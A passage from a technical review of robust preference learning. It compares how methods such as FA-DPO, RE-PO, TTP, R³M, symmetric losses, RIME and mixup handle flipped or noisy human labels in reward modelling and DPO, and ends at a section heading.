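The corrections so far use one flip rate for a whole dataset, but people make more mistakes when two outputs are nearly alike or hard to judge, and some annotators make more than others. Researchers have tried to model this variation by giving each pair its own flip probability, giving each annotator a reliability score, or treating errors as a small number of arbitrary outliers. All of these approaches need some assumption to distinguish errors from preferences.

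Li and colleagues used vision-language models as annotators and found that their errors clustered on certain pairs. In CartPole, a simulated task where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, the smallest model mislabelled 46% of pairs, mostly pairs of similar images. An agent trained on its labels still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained on labels flipped at random at the same rate. Random flips at 46% remove nearly all the evidence from every pair, while the model still labelled most of the clear pairs correctly. On a harder task, in which a robot arm moves a ball into a goal, even the largest model mislabelled 30% of pairs. In one case it failed to detect that the ball was already in the goal.

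### What an average rate does to individual pairs

Suppose annotators reverse 5% of their choices on easy pairs and 35% on hard ones, and the dataset has equally many of each. The average flip rate is 20%. With unlimited data, a forward or backward correction at that rate gives these gaps:

| Flip rate for the pair | True gap | Fitted gap, no correction | Fitted gap, corrected at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
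| 5% | 1 | 0.89 | 1.71 |
| 35% | 1 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 2 | 1.68 | No finite value |
| 35% | 2 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

The correction exaggerates preferences on easy pairs and leaves them too small on hard ones. It can also leave outputs in the wrong order. For example, if output a is 1.5 better than c but hard to compare with it, and output b is 1 better than c and easy to compare with it, the corrected gaps are 0.66 for a and 1.71 for b, so b wrongly ranks above a. Uniform flips could not reverse two outputs that were each compared only with the same third output, because the larger gap stays larger after both shrink.

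### When errors follow a feature

Errors do more damage when they favour outputs with a particular feature, as with the annotator who favours GPT-4's answers. The system can sometimes learn to produce that feature. If annotators reverse 30% of their choices for the shorter answer but only 10% of those for the longer one, a reward model trained on their labels scores the longer of two equally good answers 0.41 higher, and reinforcement learning then makes the system's answers longer.

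Errors that ignore direction can have a similar effect if they reverse most labels in some group of pairs. Suppose that when two robot clips differ greatly in joint force, the more forceful clip is truly better 80% of the time. If the noise reverses every label in this group, the labels will favour the gentler clip 80% of the time, and the model will learn to predict that people prefer gentler movement. A flip rate below one half would only weaken the true relationship.

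Li and colleagues tested several such patterns on simulated robots. They compared PEBBLE, a standard algorithm that makes no allowance for noise, with RIME, a leading noise-robust method. RIME trusts labels that the reward model already predicts well and reverses those it strongly contradicts. The table gives average returns over five runs on HalfCheetah, a running task:

| Which labels the noise reverses | Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
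|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | RIME | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Random ones | PEBBLE | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| Smallest predicted gaps | RIME | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Smallest predicted gaps | PEBBLE | 673 | 488 | 322 | 188 |
| Similar clips with small predicted gaps | RIME | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| Similar clips with small predicted gaps | PEBBLE | 672 | 634 | 514 | 280 |

RIME's filter explains much of this. If the reward model gives two clips the same score, a correct label and a reversed one both have a loss of 0.69, so the filter cannot separate them. Once the model has learned from the reversed labels, it may start to assign high losses to correct ones.

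Methods without noise handling beat RIME less consistently than the abstract of Li and colleagues' study suggests. The study reports that they did better in most settings, but it compares RIME with whichever of three rivals did best in each setting. Against PEBBLE alone, RIME had the lower average return in 18 of the 28 settings with feature-dependent noise on HalfCheetah, but in only 8 on a walking task and 4 on a four-legged robot. Returns also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations often above 100.

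The simulated noise is also harsher than most human error. When it targets small predicted gaps, it reverses every label in the group, whereas a person who can't tell two clips apart would be right half the time. Li and colleagues measured returns but did not check whether the reward models had learned to reward the features themselves, so the mechanism described above is only a likely explanation.

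### A flip probability for each pair

Xu and colleagues estimate the flip rate separately for each pair. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), applies forward correction to DPO's implicit reward but replaces the constant ε with

ε(pair) = σ(ω · h + ω₀),

where h is a short list of features and training learns the weights ω and ω₀. The features are the two responses' average length, log-probability and implicit reward, and the absolute difference between the responses on each. Training starts with a warm-up that fits the flip model to the language model's early predictions. It then alternates between updating the flip model and updating the language model.

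If the estimated flip probability is below one half, a label has less influence than in ordinary DPO. At one half it has none, and above one half it pushes the model towards the answer that was not chosen. For example, when the implicit gap is zero, a label with an estimated flip probability of 90% pushes against the recorded choice with a strength of 0.4.

The errors can be separated from the preferences because the flip model is much simpler than the preference model. It must explain the errors with a handful of features, while the language model can use the whole text to explain the preferences. Xu and colleagues prove that the corrected loss has the same minimiser as clean training if the flip probabilities are right, and that the flip model converges if the preference probabilities are right. Neither result guarantees that learning both together works. Reversing a gap and replacing ε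 by 1 − ε leaves the likelihood of a label unchanged, so training that starts badly could settle on the wrong solution.

Their experiments show how much the start matters. With 20% flips on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, accuracy on clean test pairs was 77% to 85% without the warm-up and 97% to 99% with it. In the main tests, they reversed labels according to a randomly chosen logistic rule based on the same kinds of features, and gave FA-DPO only the length features to detect it. These are the accuracies with 40% of labels flipped:

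| Method | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | Pythia-1B, dialogues | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9% | 58.6% | 65.0% |
| Conservative DPO | 53.9% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Robust DPO | 47.7% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| FA-DPO | 70.8% | 98.8% | 78.9% |

FA-DPO did about as well at 40% flips as at 20%. This is possible because the rule reversed every pair whose computed flip probability exceeded 0.8, so a method that finds the affected region can flip its labels back. People who find long answers too tiring to judge are more likely to guess, and a method can't recover a preference from guesses. On UltraFeedback without added flips, FA-DPO raised Pythia's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO.

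If errors aren't related to the chosen features, the flip model can do little better than using an average error rate. It also cannot represent a bias towards longer answers, because its features stay the same when the two responses are swapped. It could learn that people make mistakes on long pairs, but not that those mistakes favour the longer response.

If a flip model uses the size of the reward gap as a feature, flips are hard to separate from chance variation, which also depends on that size. Clean labels on pairs with gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2 have the same recorded shares as labels on pairs with gaps of 1, 2 and 4 that are flipped at rates of 23.5%, 19.7% and 10.5%, respectively. A sufficiently flexible flip model could therefore double every gap and still fit the data perfectly. The logistic form rules out some of these alternatives, but only by assumption.

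### A reliability for each annotator

Another approach estimates how far to trust each annotator. *RE-PO* (robust enhanced policy optimization; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives annotator k a reliability ηₖ, the probability that a label from that person matches the intended preference. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model to them.

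For each label, RE-PO takes the language model's probability p for the recorded choice and computes the probability that the label is correct:

w = p · ηₖ / (p · ηₖ + (1 − p)(1 − ηₖ)).

It then trains the model with w as a soft label and moves ηₖ towards the average w of that annotator's labels. Suppose an annotator prefers one output but the model favours the other by a gap of 2. The annotator's label has a 55% chance of being correct if their reliability is 0.9, but only 17% if it is 0.6. The method maximises the same likelihood as forward correction, with a learned flip rate of 1 − ηₖ for each annotator.

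Errors are distinguishable from preferences here because each person labels many pairs and one shared model has to fit everyone's choices. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model already predicts the true preference probabilities. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. In a controlled test that treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth, the estimates closely followed the reliabilities the researchers had set, for both one and two simulated annotators.

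RE-PO's main experiments do not test individual reliabilities, because the UltraFeedback-based data had no annotator identities and all labels were treated as coming from one person. RE-PO then amounts to forward correction with a single learned rate. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, it raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama-3-8B. Part of the Mistral gain depended on tuning the starting reliability, since the win rate was 35.5% at 0.9 but about 31% at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

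On MultiPref, a dataset with real identities for its 227 human annotators, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama. Cao and colleagues compared RE-PO only with ordinary DPO on these data, so any flip-rate correction might have produced the gain, even one that ignores annotator identities. Testing a version of RE-PO that assigns every annotator the same reliability would show how much the identities add.

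Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each annotator a signed trust value αₖ instead. The probability that annotator k prefers the first output is

σ(αₖ · Δ).

TriTrust-PBRL (TTP) learns the reward and the annotators' trust values together. A positive value means the annotator follows the shared reward, zero means the labels are random, and a negative value means the annotator consistently prefers the worse output. TTP can reverse the labels of annotators with negative values and learn from them. This formula describes differences in sensitivity better than it describes carelessness. If an annotator follows the reward but slips at random on 20% of labels, the trust value α would have to fall from about 0.5 on pairs with a reward gap of 2 to about 0.33 on pairs with a gap of 4.

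Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the predictions unchanged, so the labels alone cannot show which group of annotators is right. TTP initially assigns every annotator equal trust and sets the reward gaps to zero, so the first training steps follow the majority. In simulations with three reliable experts and one who reversed every preference, TTP learned the correct reward in all 200 runs, but with one reliable expert and three who reversed every preference, it learned the opposite reward in all 200. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced the zero starting gaps with large random ones, TTP learned the correct reward in only 36% of runs with three reliable experts and one reversed one.

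In robot simulations with three reliable experts and one reversed expert, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole. RIME succeeded roughly half as often, and PEBBLE almost never did. RIME and PEBBLE don't use annotator identities, so a fairer comparison is with a version of TTP that learns a flip rate for each expert. On a walking task with two reliable experts, two random experts and one reversed expert, TTP reached a return of about 950. The flip-rate version levelled off around 850 and later fell to about 700.

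An expert who consistently reverses preferences can be more useful than one who answers at random. On the same walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random experts with a reversed one raised the return from 263 to 533. The advantage disappears if the expert is inconsistent. When a simulated expert reversed preferences only some of the time, the learned trust was close to zero or slightly positive.

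### A few arbitrary outliers

R³M, the method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024), gives each comparison i its own outlier term δᵢ, without assuming which features or people cause errors. It models the probability of the recorded label as σ(Δ + δᵢ), where Δ is the gap in favour of that label. A large enough δᵢ can make any label probable, so the method adds a penalty of λ|δᵢ| to the loss. This ℓ1 penalty sets many of the terms to exactly zero.

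For fixed rewards, the best outlier term is

δᵢ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − Δ, 0).

With λ = 0.9, the term is zero unless the model contradicts the label by a gap of more than 2.20. Substituting the formula into the loss shows that R³M caps the push from any single label at λ. The cap reduces the influence of both errors and genuine minority choices. Suppose λ is 0.5, the true gap is 2 and data are unlimited. With 20% of labels flipped, R³M gives a gap of 1.47, which is closer to the truth than the 0.99 from ordinary training. With clean labels, it overestimates the gap at 2.62.

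Errors can be separated from preferences here only if the errors are rare and the other labels are enough to learn the reward. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward approaches the true one if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. For the error to shrink as fast as it would with clean data, the number of outliers must also not exceed the number of separate scores to learn. The theorem does not cover careless mistakes made at a constant rate, because their number grows as fast as the dataset. It also gives the method only weak support, because it uses a penalty of 1/n on a loss averaged over n comparisons. This is equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above, which makes every outlier term zero, so the guarantee applies to ordinary training with bounded rewards.

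The experiments are better evidence. Across three simulated robots, three kinds of noise and three noise levels, R³M had a higher average return than ordinary training in 26 of the 27 settings. One kind of noise reversed the labels on the clearest pairs. When it affected a quarter of the labels, the errors were no longer sparse, and R³M reached only 16% to 26% of the return possible with the true reward, compared with 8% to 21% for ordinary training.

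On human comparisons without added flips, R³M raised DPO's win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet judged responses to 800 prompts for each task. R³M gave nonzero outlier terms to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, and Claude's choices matched those labels less often than the rest. These shares depend on the chosen λ, so they do not estimate how many labels were wrong.

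### Minority tastes and unreliable annotators

All of these methods treat disagreement with the learned reward as evidence of error. Suppose eight of ten annotators prefer concise answers by a gap of 2, and the other two prefer detailed ones by the same gap. The share of labels for the concise answer is

0.8 · σ(2) + 0.2 · σ(−2) = 73%,

exactly what a 20% flip rate would produce if all ten preferred concise answers. Ordinary training gives a gap of 0.99. A correction for 20% flips gives 2, the majority's preference, and removes the minority's entirely. If everyone's preferences should count equally, the average gap is 1.2, and the uncorrected result is closer to it.

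Even with annotator identities, a method can treat a difference in taste as error. TTP would learn a trust value of −1 for the two people who like detail and use their labels as further evidence for concise answers. Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting a dissenting annotator's labels is appropriate only when everyone shares the same underlying objective. Without that assumption, a person with the opposite taste and a person who deliberately reverses every label produce identical data.

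A partial difference in taste is easier to confuse with carelessness. An annotator who shares the majority's view of accuracy but wants longer answers might contradict the shared model on 30% of pairs. RE-PO would then estimate this annotator's reliability at about 0.7 if the preferences are clear, and would discount their labels about accuracy as well as length. Cao and colleagues found a group of annotators with low estimated reliability in MultiPref under every setting they tried, but did not establish whether these annotators were careless or wanted something different.

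Asking annotators to judge the same pairs again, or checking whether their disagreements with others follow a feature such as response length, helps to distinguish carelessness from different preferences. But biased or malicious annotators will also repeat their answers, so the developer still has to decide whose preferences should count.

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train four reward components and mix their scores to try to avoid averaging conflicting criteria. On crowdsourced labels, their model had the highest average performance in each of three groups of robot tasks, though not on every task. The mixture weights depend on the robot's behaviour, so the model can apply different criteria to different kinds of behaviour. But each clip gets the same score whoever is judging it, so the model cannot represent two people who prefer different clips from the same pair.

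## Losses that limit the influence of any one label

The methods in the last section need some model of the errors. A simpler option is to replace the logistic loss with one that limits any single label's influence on the reward. Some of these losses are symmetric, so the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate. However, as noted earlier, symmetric losses can recover only the order of people's preferences, not their strength.

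### Why contradicted labels pull hardest

The reward gap z is the model's reward for the response labelled as better minus its reward for the other response, so z is negative when the rewards contradict the label. Under the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to z has magnitude σ(−z), so the labels that the rewards contradict most strongly have the most influence. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, call this weighting aggressive and argue that it amplifies the effect of wrong labels.

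On clean data, the weighting is useful because it concentrates training on the model's mistakes. When annotators flip some labels, it also concentrates training on those flips. Suppose the model has correctly learned a gap of 4 and the flip rate is 20%. About 21% of the labels then contradict the model, and they account for 94% of the total pull. Most of these labels are flips, so the gap shrinks.

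### Symmetric losses

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every gap z. The sigmoid loss σ(−z), the ramp loss and the unhinged loss 1 − z are all symmetric. Mean absolute error, the distance between the label and the predicted probability, equals the sigmoid loss because 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z).

Now let z be the gap in favour of the label the annotator intended. With flip rate ε, the average loss is

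(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · ℓ(−z) = (1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · (K − ℓ(z))

= (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(z) + εK.

When ε is below one half, this is the clean loss times a positive constant, plus another constant, so the same reward minimises both. The proof doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model or on the type of network. Nishimori and colleagues apply symmetric losses to DPO's implicit reward and call the method symmetric preference optimisation (SymPO).

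Substituting s for ε shows that label smoothing only rescales a symmetric loss. Backward correction only rescales it and adds a constant, so neither method changes the solution.

Flipped labels still make training harder. The factor 1 − 2ε shrinks the average training step to 60% of its size with clean labels at a flip rate of 20%, and to 20% at a flip rate of 40%, while individual labels still pull the model in conflicting directions. The proof also assumes a uniform flip rate. If the rate varies, each pair has its own factor, so pairs with many errors count for less, and a model that cannot fit every pair may reach a different compromise. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

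The losses differ in how strongly a label pulls at each gap:

| Current gap in favour of the label | Logistic | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0 | 1 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

### The loss of preference strength

If a share q of the labels favour the first output, the average sigmoid loss is

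q − (2q − 1) · σ(Δ).

With a symmetric loss, the average loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows in the majority's favour, whatever the size of the majority, so the best gap is infinite. Liang and colleagues prove the same result for probabilities, showing that the optimal model predicts 1 for the response most people prefer and 0 for the other. Symmetric losses therefore avoid flattening the gaps by pushing them towards their extremes, but the solution doesn't show how large the majority was.

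Training normally stops before the gaps become extreme, so they still partly reflect preference strength. Suppose training adjusts each pair's gap separately and stops when a unanimous pair reaches 4. A 70/30 pair would then have a gap of about 2.95 and a 55/45 pair a gap of 1.34, while the correct gaps are 0.85 and 0.20. The gaps are in the right order, but their sizes depend on how long training lasted.

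Discarding strength can also lose information about order. In the earlier example of four outputs, annotators compared a with c, b with d, and d with c. With clean labels, the logistic loss puts a slightly above b, because the sizes of the three gaps determine the difference between them. With the sigmoid loss, the same labels show that a and d beat c and that b beats d, but not whether a beats b. The rank-preservation theorem for these losses avoids this problem by assuming that every pair has some chance of appearing in the data.

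### Slow learning from hard but correct labels

The sigmoid loss gives almost no influence to a label that strongly contradicts the model, even when the label is right. Suppose the model has wrongly learned a gap of −4 for a pair and then sees only correct labels for it. If small training steps adjust the gap directly, bringing it back to zero takes about 13 times as many steps with the sigmoid loss as with the logistic loss. From −8, it takes about 330 times as many. With the ramp loss, labels for the pair have no direct effect when the gap is below −1, so the gap can recover only if labels on similar pairs move it.

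This problem arises after the first steps of DPO, because training normally begins with every implicit gap at zero, where the sigmoid and ramp losses are steepest. It affects examples that contradict what the model learns first. If most training prompts favour detailed answers, the model may soon predict that preference everywhere, and correct labels from users who asked for brevity will then have little influence.

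### Losses between the two extremes

Several methods keep part of the logistic loss. Apart from a constant factor, Liang and colleagues' robust preference optimisation (ROPO) uses

logistic loss + α · sigmoid loss,

with α = 14 in their main experiments. The pull from a strongly contradicted label falls to about a quarter of its maximum instead of to zero. They keep some logistic loss because it gives less extreme probabilities, which they think could help to avoid discrimination against minorities, and because its stronger pull may be useful on clean data.

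The logistic loss, −log p, equals the infinite sum (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded label. Truncated cross-entropy keeps only the first t terms. One term gives the sigmoid loss, and more terms bring it closer to the logistic loss. With four terms, the loss on any label is at most about 2.08, and the score gap that minimises the expected loss is finite only if fewer than 80% of annotators prefer the same response. Forward correction with an assumed flip rate of 20% has the same limit, so choosing the number of terms is similar to choosing a flip rate.

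Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, change the weights of whole pairs. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimises

−β′ · log(average of σ(z)^(1/β′)),

which gives each pair a weight proportional to σ(z)^(1/β′). If two labels have logistic losses of 0.1 and 1.0, their weights are 1.42 and 0.58 at β′ = 1, and almost exactly 2 and 0 at β′ = 0.1. The name comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which usually trains a model on the least favourable reweighting of the data. *DPO-PRO* does plan for unfavourable preference probabilities. Wu and colleagues also describe their weights as a worst case, but their formula chooses the reweighting that makes the labels most probable, so it favours pairs the model already fits.

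At the default β′ = 1, Dr. DPO minimises −log of the average σ(z), which has the same solution as the sigmoid loss. A very large β′ gives ordinary DPO. For values between these, the best gap for a pair is β′/(β′ − 1) times the log-odds of its recorded share, so β′ = 2 doubles every gap from ordinary DPO.

The next table gives the solutions with unlimited data:

| Loss | Clean labels, true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 | 20% flips, true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 |
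|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00, 2.00, 4.00 | 0.57, 0.99, 1.32 |
| Truncated, four terms | 1.74, then no finite values | 0.83, 1.71, 3.61 |
| ROPO's mixture, α = 14 | 3.25, 4.56, 6.69 | 2.46, 3.23, 3.72 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 2.00, 4.00, 8.00 | 1.14, 1.97, 2.64 |
| Sigmoid, or Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 | No finite values | No finite values |

The truncated loss comes close to the true gaps at a 20% flip rate because its cut-off happens to suit that rate. With clean labels, it exaggerates the gaps. ROPO's mixture gives finite gaps, but flipped labels change its solution, and it stretches small gaps proportionally more than large ones.

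Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on HH with Pythia-2.8B. Compared with DPO, it raised accuracy on held-out human labels from 63.6% to 66.2% without added flips and from 55.2% to 58.8% with 40% flips. At 40% flips, its win rate against the dataset's preferred responses was 61.7%, compared with 49.0% for DPO. The trained model was no further from the reference (KL divergence of 7.96, compared with 8.32), so the improvement didn't come from a weaker penalty. However, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% without added flips to 61.7% with 40% flips, while its accuracy fell by seven points. Win rates in this test are therefore a poor guide to how well the method recovered preferences.

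### Tests of symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues first tested their losses on pairs of handwritten digits. The true reward of an image was its digit, and Bradley-Terry probabilities determined the labels before any flips. They trained a small image network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes and measured how often it gave the larger digit the higher score. The table gives averages over five runs:

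| Flip rate | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Memorisation over the 100 passes probably caused the logistic loss's decline. Flattening can't explain it, because every digit met every other about equally often, and with unlimited data the logistic loss would then have kept the right order. A wrong label keeps nearly its full influence under the logistic and hinge losses until the network fits it, whereas under the ramp and sigmoid losses its influence fades once the network has learned to recognise the digits. This benefit is separate from the proof about flips, which concerns unlimited data.

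The unhinged loss did badly even without flips, although it is symmetric. Under this loss, an output's best score depends only on its wins minus its losses. The network could give scores between −20 and 20, so the best solution gives every digit from 5 to 9 a score of 20 and every digit from 0 to 4 a score of −20. That orders 25 of the 45 pairs of digits correctly and ties the other 20. Guessing on the ties gives an accuracy of 78%, close to the measured 77.7%. Flips leave this incomplete ordering unchanged.

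For language models, Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. These are the win rates:

| Dataset and flip rate | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO's loss only | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, none | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.4% | 86.3% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
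| HH, 20% | 81.8% | 80.8% | 81.6% | 83.6% | 85.1% | 84.4% |
| HH, 30% | 81.5% | 80.6% | 81.0% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| HH, 40% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 81.2% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback, none | 60.3% | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.9% | 61.2% | 63.3% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.3% | 56.8% | 58.1% | 62.9% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 57.0% | 55.4% | 56.6% | 61.0% | 60.6% | 62.8% |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 55.5% | 54.4% | 55.2% | 58.4% | 59.5% | 60.7% |

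Conservative and robust DPO roughly matched plain DPO, while the sigmoid loss had the highest win rate in six of the eight rows. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 3.0 points without added flips and by 5.2 points with 40% flips, so more than half of the 5.2-point lead existed before any flips were added. The initial 3.0-point lead could reflect errors already in the labels, but it could equally come from less overfitting or a different effective β.

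The significance tests compared ten sets of generated responses, so they don't measure how much results would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The comparison with robust DPO is also uncertain because of the sign in the formula the paper prints for it. The paper also prints the weights in conservative DPO the wrong way round, but this must be a misprint, since with no flips that formula would have trained the model to prefer the rejected responses. In the journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe performance at high noise as "competitive or higher" compared with existing robust methods, which is fair given how close ROPO's loss came.

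### Discarding or reversing high-loss labels

A developer can also remove suspicious labels. The full ROPO method alternates between training with its mixed loss and discarding the 20% of labels with the highest loss. It then generates new responses to the prompts whose labels it discarded, and adds comparisons in which an original response beats a new one. These additions keep the prompts in the data but don't restore the comparisons between the original responses.

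With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and 40% of labels flipped, DPO had a win rate of 82.7%. Using ROPO's loss alone raised this to 86.3%. Adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and then adding the new comparisons lowered it slightly to 87.7%. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component, but in these figures the loss contributed about twice as much. Without added flips, the loss alone had a win rate of 89.2%, compared with 90.6% for DPO. This suggests that the loss slightly lowers the win rate on cleaner data, although the DPO figure comes from a model that another group trained.

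*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters labels for robots that learn while new comparisons arrive. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, every reversed label must have a loss of at least −log(1 − e^(−ρ)). For ρ = 0.1, that minimum is 2.35, well above the losses of correct labels. RIME estimates this boundary from the labels it accepted as correct in the previous update and adds a margin that falls from three standard deviations to one during training. It keeps labels with a loss below the boundary, reverses those with a loss above 6.9 (where the model gives the recorded choice a probability below 0.1%) and discards the rest.

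The boundary works only if preferences are clear, since correct and reversed labels have the same loss when two clips get equal scores. The filter also depends on the model's early predictions, so Cheng and colleagues give the reward model a warm start. Before any comparisons arrive, they train it to predict an exploration bonus, which rewards unfamiliar states.

They compared RIME with other defences at a flip rate of 30%, adding each defence to PEBBLE. The walking tasks report average return, and the other two report success rates:

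| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, no defence | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36.0% | 20.2% |
| Discarding high-loss labels | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Label smoothing performed about as well as no defence. Its setting of 0.1 corresponds to a smoothing rate of 0.05 in the convention used here. Mean absolute error and truncation had higher averages than PEBBLE on every task, although the gain from mean absolute error on Walker was small compared with a standard deviation of 295. The two selection methods did best overall, but the simpler one discarded up to 30% of the labels, exactly the share that was wrong. A developer would not usually know that share.

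RIME's lead also depends on its warm start, not just its filter. On Walker, removing the warm start lowered RIME's return from 741 to 457, barely above PEBBLE's 431, while the warm start without either filter threshold gave 483. On the button task, the filter alone raised success from 22.0% to 64.7%, and adding the warm start raised it to 80.0%. Walker used 1,000 comparisons and the button task 20,000, so the filter may depend most on the warm start when labels are few.

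### Why a high loss is weak evidence of an error

Even if the model's estimated gap is correct, some labels that contradict it are genuine choices. At a flip rate of 20%, genuine choices make up 35% of the contradicting labels on pairs with a gap of 2, and 60% on pairs with a gap of 1. If a filter removes or reverses all the contradicting labels, the remaining labels all agree and the loss is lowest at an infinite gap. Filtering can therefore lose information about preference strength, as symmetric losses do. Setting a high threshold, so that the filter acts only on pairs with large gaps, reduces the problem because only 7% of contradicting labels are genuine choices at a gap of 4.

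The model may also be wrong about an entire group of pairs. Suppose people clearly prefer the longer answer in 9,500 comparisons and the shorter one in the remaining 500, where the prompt asks for brevity. Suppose also that 5% of the labels in each group are flipped, and that the model has learned only that longer is better. The labels with a high loss are then 475 wrong ones from the first group and 475 correct ones from the second. A filter that discards all 950 leaves only 25 labels on the brevity prompts, all of them wrong, so the model can't learn the exception from the remaining data.

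Changing the loss does not solve this by itself. The logistic and sigmoid losses both fall as z rises, so for a given model they rank the labels in the same order, and filtering by either one would discard the same labels. Any difference must come from what the model learned during training. On TL;DR, Liang and colleagues found that flipped labels made up 60% of the highest-loss fifth after training with ROPO's loss, compared with about 34% after DPO. Their theorem on separating clean labels from noisy ones assumes that a clean label always records the majority preference, so a genuine minority choice counts as noise.

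Luo and colleagues found flipped labels much easier to detect in a simulation than with a language model. In the simulation, they flipped labels only on pairs with gaps of at least 3.5. Discarding high-loss labels caught 94% of the flips, and 95% of the discarded labels were flips. They then tested their own method, RW-DPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped at random. RW-DPO gives full weight to labels the model agrees with and less to those it contradicts. It flagged about 30% of the flips and 11% to 13% of the other labels, so at most half of the flagged labels were flips.

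Averaged over the three flip rates, RW-DPO still won 54.1% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels, while DPO trained on the flipped labels won 40.7%. PLC-DPO, which partly mixes each label with its reverse, won 54.0%, although its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO without added flips, even though they predicted clean preferences slightly less accurately. Much of their advantage must therefore come from something other than finding the wrong labels, most likely from limiting how far the model fits each label.

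## Mixup and other data augmentation

Data augmentation makes extra training examples from existing comparisons and keeps every label, whereas filtering removes suspect ones. Mixup averages two comparisons along with their labels, which makes individual errors harder to memorise but does not undo the flattening they cause. Other methods alter the outputs and keep the label, so they copy any error in it. A third group builds new pairs to stop the reward model from relying on features such as length, which helps against bias but not against randomly flipped labels.

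### How mixup combines comparisons

Zhang, Cissé and colleagues introduced mixup for classification in 2017. It picks two training examples at random and averages both the inputs and the labels:

mixed input = λ · x₁ + (1 − λ) · x₂

mixed label = λ · y₁ + (1 − λ) · y₂

Mixup blends two training examples and their labels using a weight λ. With λ = 0.7, a photograph of a cat and one of a dog become a blended image labelled "70% cat, 30% dog". Mixup usually draws a new λ for each mixture from a Beta(α, α) distribution, as *MergeMix* (2025) does for images, and α controls how thoroughly the examples mix. At α = 1, all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the smaller share averages 25%. At α = 0.2, most weights are close to 0 or 1, and the smaller share averages 10%.

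A comparison has two outputs and one label. Mixup can combine two comparisons by averaging their first outputs, their second outputs and their labels. For robot clips of equal length, this means averaging the joint positions, speeds and motor commands at each time step. A developer can also average the network's internal representations of the outputs, known as embeddings.

Heo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied mixup to preference labels for robot tasks in *Mixing Corrupted Preferences for Robust and Feedback-Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MCP, is meant to reduce the effect of each wrong label by mixing it with others, and it needs no separate model to detect errors.

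### What mixing does to the reward gaps

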